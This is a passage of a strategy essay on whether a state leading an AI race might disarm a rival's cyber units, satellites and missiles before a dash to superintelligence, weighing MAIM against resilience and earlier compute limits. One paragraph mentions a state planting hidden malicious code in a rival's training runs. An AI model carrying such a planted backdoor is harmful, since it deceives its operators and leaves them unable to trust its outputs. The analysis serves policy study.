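### How long the leader has to hold off sabotage

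A state that reached superintelligence unharmed would gain what Mazarr calls "a veto power" over its rival's sabotage strategy. If a government thinks it can do so, the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry.

In Mazarr's argument, the protection comes from superintelligence itself, so the project remains exposed until the end of the dash. An attack before then would have to succeed using the weaker AI and ordinary military forces the leader already had. The damage would also have to last long enough, and the slower state would have to be unable to do much with whatever survived. Mazarr does not argue that any of this is possible.

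If the leader starts its dash on the day of the attack, it succeeds when:

*breakout time + delay caused by surviving sabotage < time to repair + time to act after repairs*

In the earlier hypothetical case, the breakout takes eight months and repairs take a year. If the slower state then needs two weeks to act, surviving hackers and agents can delay the leader by up to four and a half months and it will still finish in time. If the breakout takes 14 months, the leader's attack fails even if nothing survives it, because the slower state recovers before the leader finishes.

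A very short breakout time makes disarming easier but may also make it unnecessary. In the same example, the slower state originally needed three and a half months to notice a dash, decide what to do and act. If breakout took only two months, the leader could finish first without attacking anyone. MIRI raises a similar problem for MAIM itself, arguing that if the red line is fully automated AI research, the step from acceptable use to a decisive advantage may be so short that monitoring and responding in time would be practically impossible. The case for disarming first is therefore strongest when breakout is slow enough that the slower state could otherwise sabotage it, but fast enough to finish before that state recovers from being disarmed.

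Mazarr doubts that a single finish line exists and prefers restraint and resilience to threats of sabotage. His claim about a veto works best as a criticism of MAIM that accepts MAIM's own assumptions. If progress is gradual, the protection may come gradually too. AI well short of superintelligence might make a data centre's software much harder to break into, but a new missile defence would still take time to build and deploy. Fearon notes that engineering and production nearly always delay the use of a new idea. The leader might therefore be safe from hackers while still vulnerable to missiles.

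### Attack as a form of protection

Mueller's chapter is about how to prevent attacks on AI projects, but it comes close to describing the option of disarming a rival first. He groups the ways to prevent attacks into three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

Protection mostly means hardening. The state has to commit most of the resources in advance and accept slower AI progress, and an attacker can still target whatever remains exposed. A leader that thinks arriving first is extremely valuable will object most to the delay, and may find disarming the slower state more attractive than spending years on hardening, even though hardening is much less provocative.

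Mueller adds that a state could protect itself by mounting preventive attacks of its own, reducing its adversary's offensive capabilities before the adversary uses them or potentially even develops them. He warns that such attacks between the United States and China could escalate, possibly into a major war. If the victim could tell who was responsible, it might also conclude that the attacker was preparing for war. Mueller advises against secret preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless a government is confident that they are worthwhile and is ready for exposure or escalation.

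Mueller's chapter therefore supports the claim that a state might attack to protect its AI projects, but not that doing so would be wise. It also doesn't discuss the leader using the resulting safety to rush toward a breakout. Mueller does mention that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to preserve its advantage, but by then the leader would have completed at least part of its breakout.

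Mueller mentions the option of reassuring rivals by leaving AI projects deliberately vulnerable. A state that does this cannot also maximise its protection.

### Deterring the saboteurs

The leader might also leave the slower state's forces intact but make them too dangerous to use. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage, while hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They call the overall strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines, and it keeps a decisive American victory possible.

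The leader probably could not deter sabotage just by threatening to damage the slower state's AI projects in return. Mueller, citing an earlier commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Mazarr, writes that a state losing the race might happily sacrifice its own projects to damage the leader's more valuable ones. The leader would have to threaten something the slower state valued more, but a threat to start a wider war over a damaged training run may not be believable.

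Hardening and retaliation could make up for each other's weaknesses. Retaliation may deter a large missile strike because it would be obvious who launched it. Hackers might hope to avoid blame, but good security can stop them. Mueller points out that defences do little to discourage attempts that have almost no downside for the attacker, since even a tiny chance of success may justify another try. But the leader could tolerate many attempts as long as they failed.

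Delaney's later review for IAPS recommends much the same combination to anyone who prefers an American race over MAIM, and adds commitments meant to convince China that the United States would not use its advantage to crush it. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that events will go as MAIM describes. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show how MAIM could fail without a disarming attack.

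The weakness of this strategy is that the slower state may be desperate. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. But Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race could plausibly feel similarly desperate. A larger prize for the leading state makes this problem worse, because it usually means a larger loss for the slower one.

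### How the threat could invite an attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object to MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argue, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, that neither side would know exactly when the other's AI had become dangerous, so each would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They fear that misperception would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are a form of self-defence.

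The commentary is about attacks on AI projects, but the same uncertainty would affect attacks on the means of sabotage. If the leader finds the slower state's hackers inside a data centre, it may not know whether they are there to spy or to destroy. If it removes them, the slower state may not know whether this is routine security or the start of a disarming attack, and it has a reason to use its remaining access before losing that too. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

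Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that a state might not know that an opponent's secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. A slower state in this position would keep threatening sabotage it could no longer carry out.

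Mazarr says that MAIM's threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that MAIM would be profoundly destabilising. These two criticisms can both be true, because a force can be too weak to stop a dash and still alarming enough to provoke an attack, much as Wohlstetter feared that exposed missiles in Europe would be.

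If each side has penetrated the other's military systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, and Fearon thinks this could be a mild force for peace. A disarming attack would be complicated, since it would have to disable hackers, satellites and command links at nearly the same time. However, Fearon expects this effect only if the two sides' capabilities are roughly equal. A leader with much better AI might be confident that its systems had not been penetrated, while the slower state could no longer trust its own.

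## The view that the threat of sabotage would survive

Proponents of MAIM think that a leader would struggle to remove every threat to its project and that trying would alert the slower state. They make the second argument about hardening and say little about an attack on the slower state's hackers and missiles, so this account of their answer to such an attack is partly a reconstruction.

### Many ways to stop a project

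An AI project depends on electricity, chips, software and staff, and a saboteur can target any of them. Hendrycks gave examples in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). A state could disable the power plant that supplies a data centre, which he thinks would make missile strikes unnecessary. It could use an undiscovered flaw in the messaging service Slack to read the internal discussions of the leading AI companies, or break into the phones of a few decision-makers. It could also pressure researchers who have family in China.

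A defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds theft to the list. The commenter argues that the slower state is in danger because its AI lags behind the leader's, and that stealing the leader's model narrows that gap, much as ruining a training run does.

Having many methods of sabotage helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose the slower state has five, each with an independent 30% chance of stopping the project for long enough. The chance that at least one works is about 83%. If the leader eliminates three of them, it falls to 51%. The threat survives, but the leader's chance of finishing rises from about one in six to about one in two, and a government that badly wanted superintelligence might accept those odds. Several methods probably also share a weak point, such as reliance on the same intelligence about which site matters, so the real fall could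 be steeper.

Most of Hendrycks's examples are also ways of spying. The slower state might learn from a company's messages that a dash had begun, but reading them wouldn't stop it. Few methods could halt a large project for months, and one of them, cutting off the supply of chips, works slowly against a leader that already has its hardware.

Nuclear weapons would be the hardest means of sabotage to remove. Delaney's review for IAPS ranks the actions China might take by severity, and the most severe is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the continent, which could set AI development back by years. The United States probably couldn't intercept every warhead, and China would not need access to American networks or knowledge of which data centre housed the project. Fearon thinks that countermeasures could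 protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, so China might well keep this option after it could no longer hack the project.

Delaney thinks China is much less likely to take the severe actions than the mild ones. An electromagnetic pulse that blacked out a continent would be an act of nuclear war. Conventional missiles are a poor substitute, because the United States apparently could not tell that a strike by China's long-range missiles was non-nuclear. Without its hackers, China could perhaps still stop an American breakout, but only by risking a nuclear exchange.

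Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that in dire circumstances states may threaten assets unrelated to AI. A leader that buries a few data centres still has ports and power lines that it can't bury. Hendrycks says in the podcast that China could take down an American power grid without much difficulty, and that the United States would probably do the same in return. This kind of threat deters by punishment, so it works only if the forces that would carry it out would survive the leader's attack. Nuclear strategists call this a second-strike requirement, and MAIM's proponents say their scheme can do without it.

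### A threat that does not wait for an attack

In response to Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about retaliation after a first strike, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM relies on acting before an attack, so it does not need forces that can survive one and strike back. They add that nuclear deterrence itself has worked even though events have strained its assumptions.

This view is right about a leader that attempts a breakout without attacking anyone, because all the slower state's hackers and missiles would then be available to stop it. The commenter makes the related point that sabotaging a rival's AI project would not generally prevent the rival from sabotaging one's own. A country's cyber units could keep operating after its data centres were destroyed.

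But a leader that disarms its rival before beginning its dash would attack the rival's cyber units. To be used for preemption, those units would have to survive that attack, just as a retaliatory force would. The reply therefore answers the objection about retaliation but not the one about disarming. It may even make the problem worse, since Wohlstetter thought that weapons suited only to striking first were the most likely to invite an attack.

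The slower state can do some of the damage in advance, an option that a nuclear power relying on retaliation lacks. Delaney's review for IAPS suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely say that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust its models with military work, and would find it harder to turn them into a decisive advantage. Code already inside a model stays there after the hackers who planted it lose their access. A false claim of sabotage might also be nearly as hard to rule out as a true one.

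Hendrycks and Khoja also set MAIM the fairly modest goal of holding for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably. They think it would be useful even against a leader that raced anyway, because the leader would have to spend money on protection. The modest goal may not help much here, since the leader could be most tempted to dash during those years.

Another of their arguments applies better here. They say critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. By the same reasoning, the leader in any such race would want to be rid of hackers who could stop it, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. This is largely true, but MAIM's proponents also want states to prepare more thoroughly for sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States should spy more on foreign AI programmes and develop cyberattacks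 on data centres and the power plants around them. If the slower state made similar preparations, its sabotage forces would be harder to eliminate, but the leader would have more reason to try.

### Hardening as a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja treat serious hardening as an escalation in itself. They argue that if a leader fortifies its projects, refuses inspections and negotiations, and carries on despite milder sabotage, other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not specify those steps, which on MAIM's ladder of escalation would presumably include open cyberattacks and physical strikes.

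MAIM's proponents argue that the slower state could sabotage a fortified site during construction, because fortification would take years and the project would be exposed until it was finished. Hendrycks says that nobody could secretly build a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, because satellites would detect it and people would notice that several hundred top researchers had disappeared. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay thinks a state could threaten sabotage without any agreement, by announcing that it would not tolerate a large underground data centre.

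Hardening is weaker evidence of a planned dash than this suggests, because a leader that only wanted to keep thieves out might harden too. Suppose the slower state thinks the leader has a 10% chance of planning a dash. If a leader with such a plan would certainly harden its projects, and one without it would do so half the time, seeing the hardening should raise the estimate only to about 18%. Refusing inspections and ignoring earlier sabotage would raise it further. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on all of these signs together, which is more reasonable than treating any hardening as hostile.

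They would also like states to agree not to harden in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. The commenter describes a fuller version, in which states keep their AI projects vulnerable as the technology changes. States might keep their computing power concentrated even after they could spread it out, and disclose how much they have, where it is and what they use it for. Delaney's review for IAPS lists two further measures for people who favour MAIM. States could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. They could also stop short of level 5 cybersecurity, the standard meant to keep out even the most capable governments, so that a rival could use hackers and would be less likely to use missiles.

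Hendrycks cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed one another to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so the precedent is not entirely encouraging. The ABM Treaty's ban on nationwide missile defences is a closer parallel, because it too preserved a threat by limiting protection against it.

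The ABM Treaty, however, relied on both superpowers having nuclear forces that could survive an attack. An agreement against fortification would leave the slower state's hackers and command links as exposed as before. It might make disarming the rival first more attractive, because a leader that could no longer protect its project with rock and air defences would have only one way left to escape sabotage. It would also make disarming harder, since even a small surviving force could seriously damage an unprotected project. States would therefore also need to agree not to attack each other's means of sabotage. Such an agreement would be awkward to write, because no government is likely to promise to leave foreign hackers in its networks.

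### An attack that would announce a dash

The argument about warning looks stronger when applied to disarming first. A leader has many ordinary reasons to improve its security but few to disable a nuclear-armed rival's satellites. The same slower state starts with a 10% estimate that a dash is coming. If a leader planning a dash had a 30% chance of launching a disarming attack, and any other leader had a 1% chance, an attack would raise that estimate to about 77%.

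This would partly solve a problem that critics see in MAIM. In the essay on observability published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold worries that rivals cannot see each other's AI development clearly and that a sudden advance might catch them off guard. A slower state could easily miss the start of a secret training run, but it would notice the loss of its satellites. In the earlier hypothetical case, the slower state needed two months to notice the dash. If the attack reveals the dash at once, whatever forces survive have six and a half months to damage the project, instead of four and a half.

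The attack might also make the slower state more willing to act. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They think a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was plainly improving itself rapidly. If the leading state attacked first, it would no longer look harmless, and its willingness to risk war would suggest that it took superintelligence very seriously. The slower state would also have a much easier legal case, since it could claim self-defence against an attack that had already happened.

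A surprise attack gives rivals less useful warning than hardening does. When a leader fortifies its projects, its rivals have years of warning while the projects are still exposed, but a surprise attack warns the slower state only as it loses the forces it would have used. That warning is useful only to the extent that some of those forces survive. For the defenders' argument to hold fully, the slower state would need to detect the preparations for the attack. These might be visible, since the leader would have to locate many targets and prepare to hit them at nearly the same time, but cyber operations involve far less movement than an ordinary military attack.

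Some parts of a disarming campaign might also give no warning. The slower state might mistake the removal of its hackers for routine security, not realising that it was happening everywhere at once. A war would hide the campaign better. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If the two sides were already fighting over Taiwan, the leader could attack satellites and cyber units for ordinary military reasons, and the slower state might not suspect a dash.

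### Delaney's three premises

In his review for IAPS, Delaney bases his estimate of about 25% on three premises. The first is that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would stop being a great power. He thinks China is likely to expect this because automated research could turn a small lead into a large one and China watches American AI closely. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

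The second premise is that China will act on this fear and cause a delay of at least six months. China has a strong reason to act, because no promise the United States made beforehand could reliably bind it once it had become dominant. But China might hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up by stealing American models.

The third is that the United States will then back down. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too. But hawks might prevail in Washington, or training might continue underground or across many scattered sites.

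None of the premises covers a leader that attacks the means of sabotage first. The second comes closest, but it combines China's willingness to sabotage with its ability to do so. A disarming attack would probably make China more willing but less able. It would also make the first premise more likely, since it would convince many doubters in Beijing. The third would become less likely, because an American government that had already accepted the risk of war would find it harder to back down. The table illustrates these changes with invented figures.

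| | China expects disempowerment | China delays US AI by six months | The US backs down | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates, with no disarming attack | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| An attack that destroys most means of sabotage | 95% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| An attack that leaves most of them intact | 95% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

If the first and third figures were 95% and 40%, China would need about a 66% chance of still causing the delay to bring the total back to Delaney's 25%. That is slightly more than he gave it with its forces untouched, so greater alarm in Beijing would not make up for losing much of its means of sabotage.

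Whether a six-month delay is enough depends on how far China is behind the United States. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated the gap at about six months, in which case the delay would roughly cancel the American lead. If the gap were larger, China would need to cause a longer delay or several in a row.

Delaney also notes that if the United States expected China to sabotage its projects, and expected to back down in response, its best strategy might be not to race visibly, which leaves open racing in secret. He thinks whether any MAIM arrangement lasts depends heavily on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rival's compliance will feel pressure to break out first.

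## The view that resilience, restraint or earlier limits should remove the incentive

Some strategists agree that a race to superintelligence could end in war, but do not want peace to depend on each side's ability to sabotage the other's projects. Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make themselves harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, want the United States to prepare to get through the arrival of AGI, whichever country reaches it first. David Abecassis, in an essay published by MIRI, would keep the threat of force but apply it much earlier, when a state gathers the chips it needs. Mazarr and Abecassis do not discuss a leading state that disables its rival's hackers and missiles before a dash for superintelligence, so the effect of their proposals on the incentive to do so has to be inferred.

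### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, depends on his premise that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He argues that so many causes interact in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making that even a hugely intelligent system may bring limited gains there. He also thinks progress will probably need new kinds of model beyond today's language models, which would spread it over several technical paths. No one could then gain absolute dominance in a single moment. He worries more about a series of smaller emergencies that destroying another country's data centres would not prevent, such as a terrorist using AI to invent a pathogen or a system causing harm that nobody intended.

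The proposal has four parts. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress and would work together on dangers that both fear. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate anyone. The second part is better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, which Mazarr expects to become more important than reporting on foreign militaries. The third is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth, resilience, is the centre of the plan. It covers protection of AI sites, safer infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, public training and preparation for working with damaged systems.

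Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, and he presents resilience as the counterpart of secure nuclear forces. But MAIM threatens a state for building superintelligence, whereas Mazarr wants to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools" against a state that attacks with it. Under his approach, the leading state could finish its project undisturbed, and other states would have to rely on surviving whatever it did next.

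The promise not to preempt covers only attacks on AI progress, so the leading state could keep it and still wipe the computers that the slower state's hackers work from. To discourage such disarming attacks, the two governments would have to extend the promise to each other's cyber units, satellites and command links. Mazarr admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

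He thinks the current mood is fairly calm. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This could change, he says, if a single threshold appeared that forced one side to face strategic defeat. Belief in such a threshold might be enough. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. Participants don't face the consequences of their advice, so this is weak evidence about real governments, but it suggests that gradual progress will calm leaders only if they recognise that it is gradual.

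Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM. That reply is strong only if a lead can become decisive. If Mazarr is right that it can't, there is also much less need for MAIM.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller propose an AGI Rideout strategy that applies a similar idea to the arrival of AGI. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appeared. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

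An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the strategy in more detail. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly reject large preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because these could themselves cause catastrophic escalation. They also think that a sprint to AGI relies on too many assumptions. The United States would have to reach AGI first, gain the benefits quickly and keep them, while rivals refrained from attacking and society coped with the disruption. If each of these five assumptions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third.

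According to the review, the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The centre would monitor foreign projects and try to spot destabilising military uses early enough for the United States to develop countermeasures. The reviewer sees a contradiction, because the strategy also criticises MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. The contradiction seems only partial. A new drone or missile defence has to leave the laboratory before it can do harm, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing it than of judging how capable an unreleased model is. But a cyberweapon built to disable a rival's hackers might give no such warning.

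Countermeasures could weaken the motive for disarming first, since superintelligence is less valuable if other countries can blunt the weapons it produces. But Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States, which is usually assumed to be the leader. If only the leader became resilient, the slower state would be no safer than before. It would need its own version of Rideout, including backups for its command links and new ways into the leader's networks.

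The reviewer's most serious objection is that a self-improving AI might pull ahead so quickly that withstanding its arrival would only postpone defeat. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly think the benefits may spread gradually and fast followers may catch up. Their strategy therefore depends on much the same assumption as Mazarr's.

### Moving the limit back to chips

Abecassis accepts that states may need to threaten each other, but he thinks MAIM draws its line in the wrong place. Using earlier work on deterrence, including a study by Mazarr, he lists seven conditions for success:

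1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. Others can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate clearly where it is.
4. The threatening state is able to respond.
5. It is willing to respond.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the gain.
7. The other side pays attention to costs and benefits.

MAIM's main suggested line, fully automated AI research, does badly on the first three criteria, partly because AI advances too gradually for any one step to justify a response. A state also can't easily avoid approaching the line, because making a model better at programming in general also makes it better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. Foreign governments have to judge all this from outside.

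Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see one. It could threaten something unrelated to AI until the other side let inspectors in, but he notes that states tend to resist blackmail.

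His alternative is to prevent the development of advanced AI by limiting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Other states could monitor and stop these activities much more easily. He acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, had made a similar proposal in a 2023 TIME article, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike.

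An earlier limit would also make disarming first harder, though Abecassis does not say so. In the earlier hypothetical case, the leader needs eight months to break out, and the slower state needs twelve and a half months to repair its forces and use them. If the leader had obeyed a ban on large data centres, it would have to build one after its attack. Matching the quickest completed build would take about four months, so the leader would finish after 12 months, with two weeks to spare. A gigawatt site on the fastest planned schedule would take a year, and the slower state would recover seven and a half months before the leader finished. The leader would do better if it had secretly built the site or stockpiled chips beforehand, so the limit would need reliable monitoring long before any crisis.

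An obvious problem with earlier limits is that the leader has already exceeded them. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of the country's GDP. An agreement would have to close or supervise many existing sites, and the country with the most computing power would give up the most. Until it did, a leader planning a dash could use the clusters it already had.

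In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* assessed new commitments to restraint from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. But these commitments do not bind governments, and a slower state worried about a rival's dash ahead would want something it could check for itself.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what a more complete deal might look like. In this scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", partly by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily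 reach them.

This arrangement could be a strong safeguard against disarming first. The leading state might hope to blind the slower state's long-range missiles, but it could hardly expect to eliminate every unit able to attack a data centre just across the border. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations while ignoring their interests as sovereign countries. One reply to the first objection is that a state that lost its data centres could still send missiles or soldiers against its rival's, so neither side would gain much by striking first. The second objection seems harder to answer, because either host could refuse to take part or later decide to defend the site.

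### A silo or a city?

Mazarr would protect AI projects from attack, while the plan in *AI 2040* would leave them open to it. The nuclear debate supports both approaches, since protecting missile silos tended to calm a rival and protecting cities tended to alarm one. Which lesson applies depends on whether a data centre is more like a silo or a city.

Mazarr treats data centres like missile silos, as targets that an enemy might want to destroy early in a crisis. If the enemy can't destroy them, there is less reason to rush. Under MAIM, data centres are more like cities, because their vulnerability restrains their owner.

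Comparing a data centre to a missile silo or a city doesn't quite work. A missile is no more dangerous after eight months in a well-protected silo, but a data centre might produce superintelligence in that time. A city is valuable to its owner but doesn't threaten anybody. The closest nuclear counterpart is probably the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which produced the material for China's first bomb. Stronger defences around a plant like that would not have reassured a rival that feared the finished weapon.

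Protecting data centres may also have different effects in the two states. If the slower state runs its cyber defences and sabotage operations on its own AI, its data centres are part of its deterrent, and protecting them should be stabilising, as it is with missile silos. When the leader protects the site of a possible dash, the effect is closer to defending a city, so the same kind of bunker could alarm its rival.

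Data centres also run everyday services. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Iranian strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain during the 2026 Gulf conflict. The damage was moderate, but the strikes disrupted services from banking to consumer apps. Governments now have a good reason to defend data centres from enemies with no interest in superintelligence, so a rival can't infer much from defences around a site that hosts banking services. It would have more reason to be suspicious of defences around a site used only to train frontier models.

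States might protect data centres that serve customers and leave those that train models exposed. Wildeford and Delaney mention an agreement to make the infrastructure for AI development more specialised as one option for upholding MAIM, and this would help to keep the two apart. At present, though, a company can often use the same chips to serve customers one month and train a model the next.

### Protection makes a dash safer

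Hardening reduces the leader's need to attack the slower state's forces, but it also makes a dash more likely to succeed. In an example with invented figures, restraint gives the leader a payoff of 0. A dash reduces the payoff by 3, and disarming the slower state first reduces it by another 4, mostly because of the risk of war. If the leader's project is exposed, a dash has a 20% chance of success, or 80% if the leader disarms the slower state first. If the project is hardened, the chances are 70% and 90%.

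| | Dash without attacking | Disarm first, then dash | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed project, prize worth 10 | 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 | 0.8 × 10 − 7 = 1 | Disarm first |
| Hardened project, prize worth 10 | 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 | Dash without attacking |
| Exposed project, prize worth 4 | 0.2 × 4 − 3 = −2.2 | 0.8 × 4 − 7 = −3.8 | Restraint |
| Hardened project, prize worth 4 | 0.7 × 4 − 3 = −0.2 | 0.9 × 4 − 7 = −3.4 | Restraint |

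With the larger prize, hardening prevents the disarming attack but not the dash. It can also tempt a leader that would otherwise have shown restraint. An exposed leader acts only if the prize is worth more than 8.75, while a hardened one dashes if it is worth more than about 4.3.

Whether this is a good trade depends on which outcome is worse. Delaney's review for IAPS suggests that people should prioritize avoiding escalation if they think sabotage is likely enough to cause a nuclear war and that such a war would be catastrophic enough. It also suggests that people who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause should want the United States to slow down, even at some risk of war. Delaney therefore gives separate recommendations for those who prefer an American race and those who prefer MAIM. He does not discuss disarming first, so the effects in the last column are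 inferences.

| Recommendation | For those who prefer | Likely effect on disarming first |
|---|---|---|
| Harden data centres and invest in training across many sites | Racing | The leader has less need to attack, but a dash is safer |
| Make credible commitments not to crush China | Racing | China has less reason for sabotage, so the leader has less to fear |
| Commit to severe retaliation for sabotage | Racing | The leader has less need to attack if China believes the threat |
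| Build data centres in remote places | MAIM | China can order sabotage more easily, so the leader has more to fear |
| Stop short of level 5 cybersecurity | MAIM | Removing China's hackers is more valuable, but the leader has to remove nearly all of them |
| Make China more concerned about a race | MAIM | China is readier to use whatever forces survive |
| Prepare war plans for halting a rival's AI | MAIM | Sabotage can begin sooner, which gives the leader more reason to prevent it |

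Mazarr does not want a race, but two of his main measures, hardening and reassurance, are also measures that a racing state would take. To Beijing, an America that followed his advice might look much like one preparing for a breakout. The anonymous reviewer of AGI Rideout similarly objects that China could see resilience as such preparation.

Some of Delaney's recommendations apply whichever outcome one prefers, and the most relevant here is research into verification. A site can be both well defended and open to inspectors. Regular inspections could show that a buried data centre was not running automated AI research, so its owner would be safer and others would not have to assume the worst. However, the leading state could expel the inspectors once its fortifications were complete. This would clearly warn the slower state, but perhaps too late for it to act.

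### Keeping the gap small

The best reply to the objection is that both sides should be resilient and neither should get far ahead. In the example above, a leader whose prize is worth only 4 chooses restraint whether or not its project is hardened. The prize is smaller if the rival has nearly equal AI, protected infrastructure and nuclear forces that would survive an attack, because superintelligence would then bring only a modest advantage. Resilience in the slower state also makes a disarming strike less likely to work.

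Delaney's review for IAPS supports part of this reply. He thinks supremacy would depend on the difference in capability, so the United States would not automatically gain it by reaching superintelligence a week before China. China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI stays nearly as good. The defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's essay agrees that a small gap weakens the incentive for sabotage, but warns that a short lead in time could become a large lead in capability if progress accelerated.

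Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If some measure of AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 19% better than the slower state's. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as good. Two states could therefore remain three months apart and still go from near equality to a dangerous imbalance. Mazarr's reply works well if progress stays gradual, but it is weakest during the kind of rapid self-improvement that MAIM's proponents fear.

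Few American proposals aim for equality. Mazarr writes of "staying even", but his specific advice is that the United States should not fall behind, and China could adopt the same goal. If both countries wanted to avoid falling behind and could not measure each other's progress accurately, they would probably end up racing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in computing power. A later RAND strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would preserve as many options as possible, including technology for verifying agreements, but its stated purpose is to secure an American geopolitical advantage.

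Rivals can also compete on resilience. A RAND paper from July 2026 argues that if damaging AI incidents become common, the ability to manage them may be a strategic advantage for a company or a country. A leader that could recover quickly from accidents might also be willing to take more risks in a dash for a breakout.

The gap would close only if the leader shared its advances, as in *AI 2040*, or the slower state stole them. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft might keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Mazarr recommends much stronger cybersecurity, which would make theft harder and so could preserve the gap that makes a dash attractive.

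## When does disarming first pay?

The leader can hold back, dash openly and risk sabotage, or disarm the slower state and then dash. The best choice depends on how much superintelligence is worth, how likely sabotage is to succeed and how dangerous a disarming attack would be. A simple model can illustrate the leader's reasoning, but all its numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate what any government would do.

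### A model of the leader's choice

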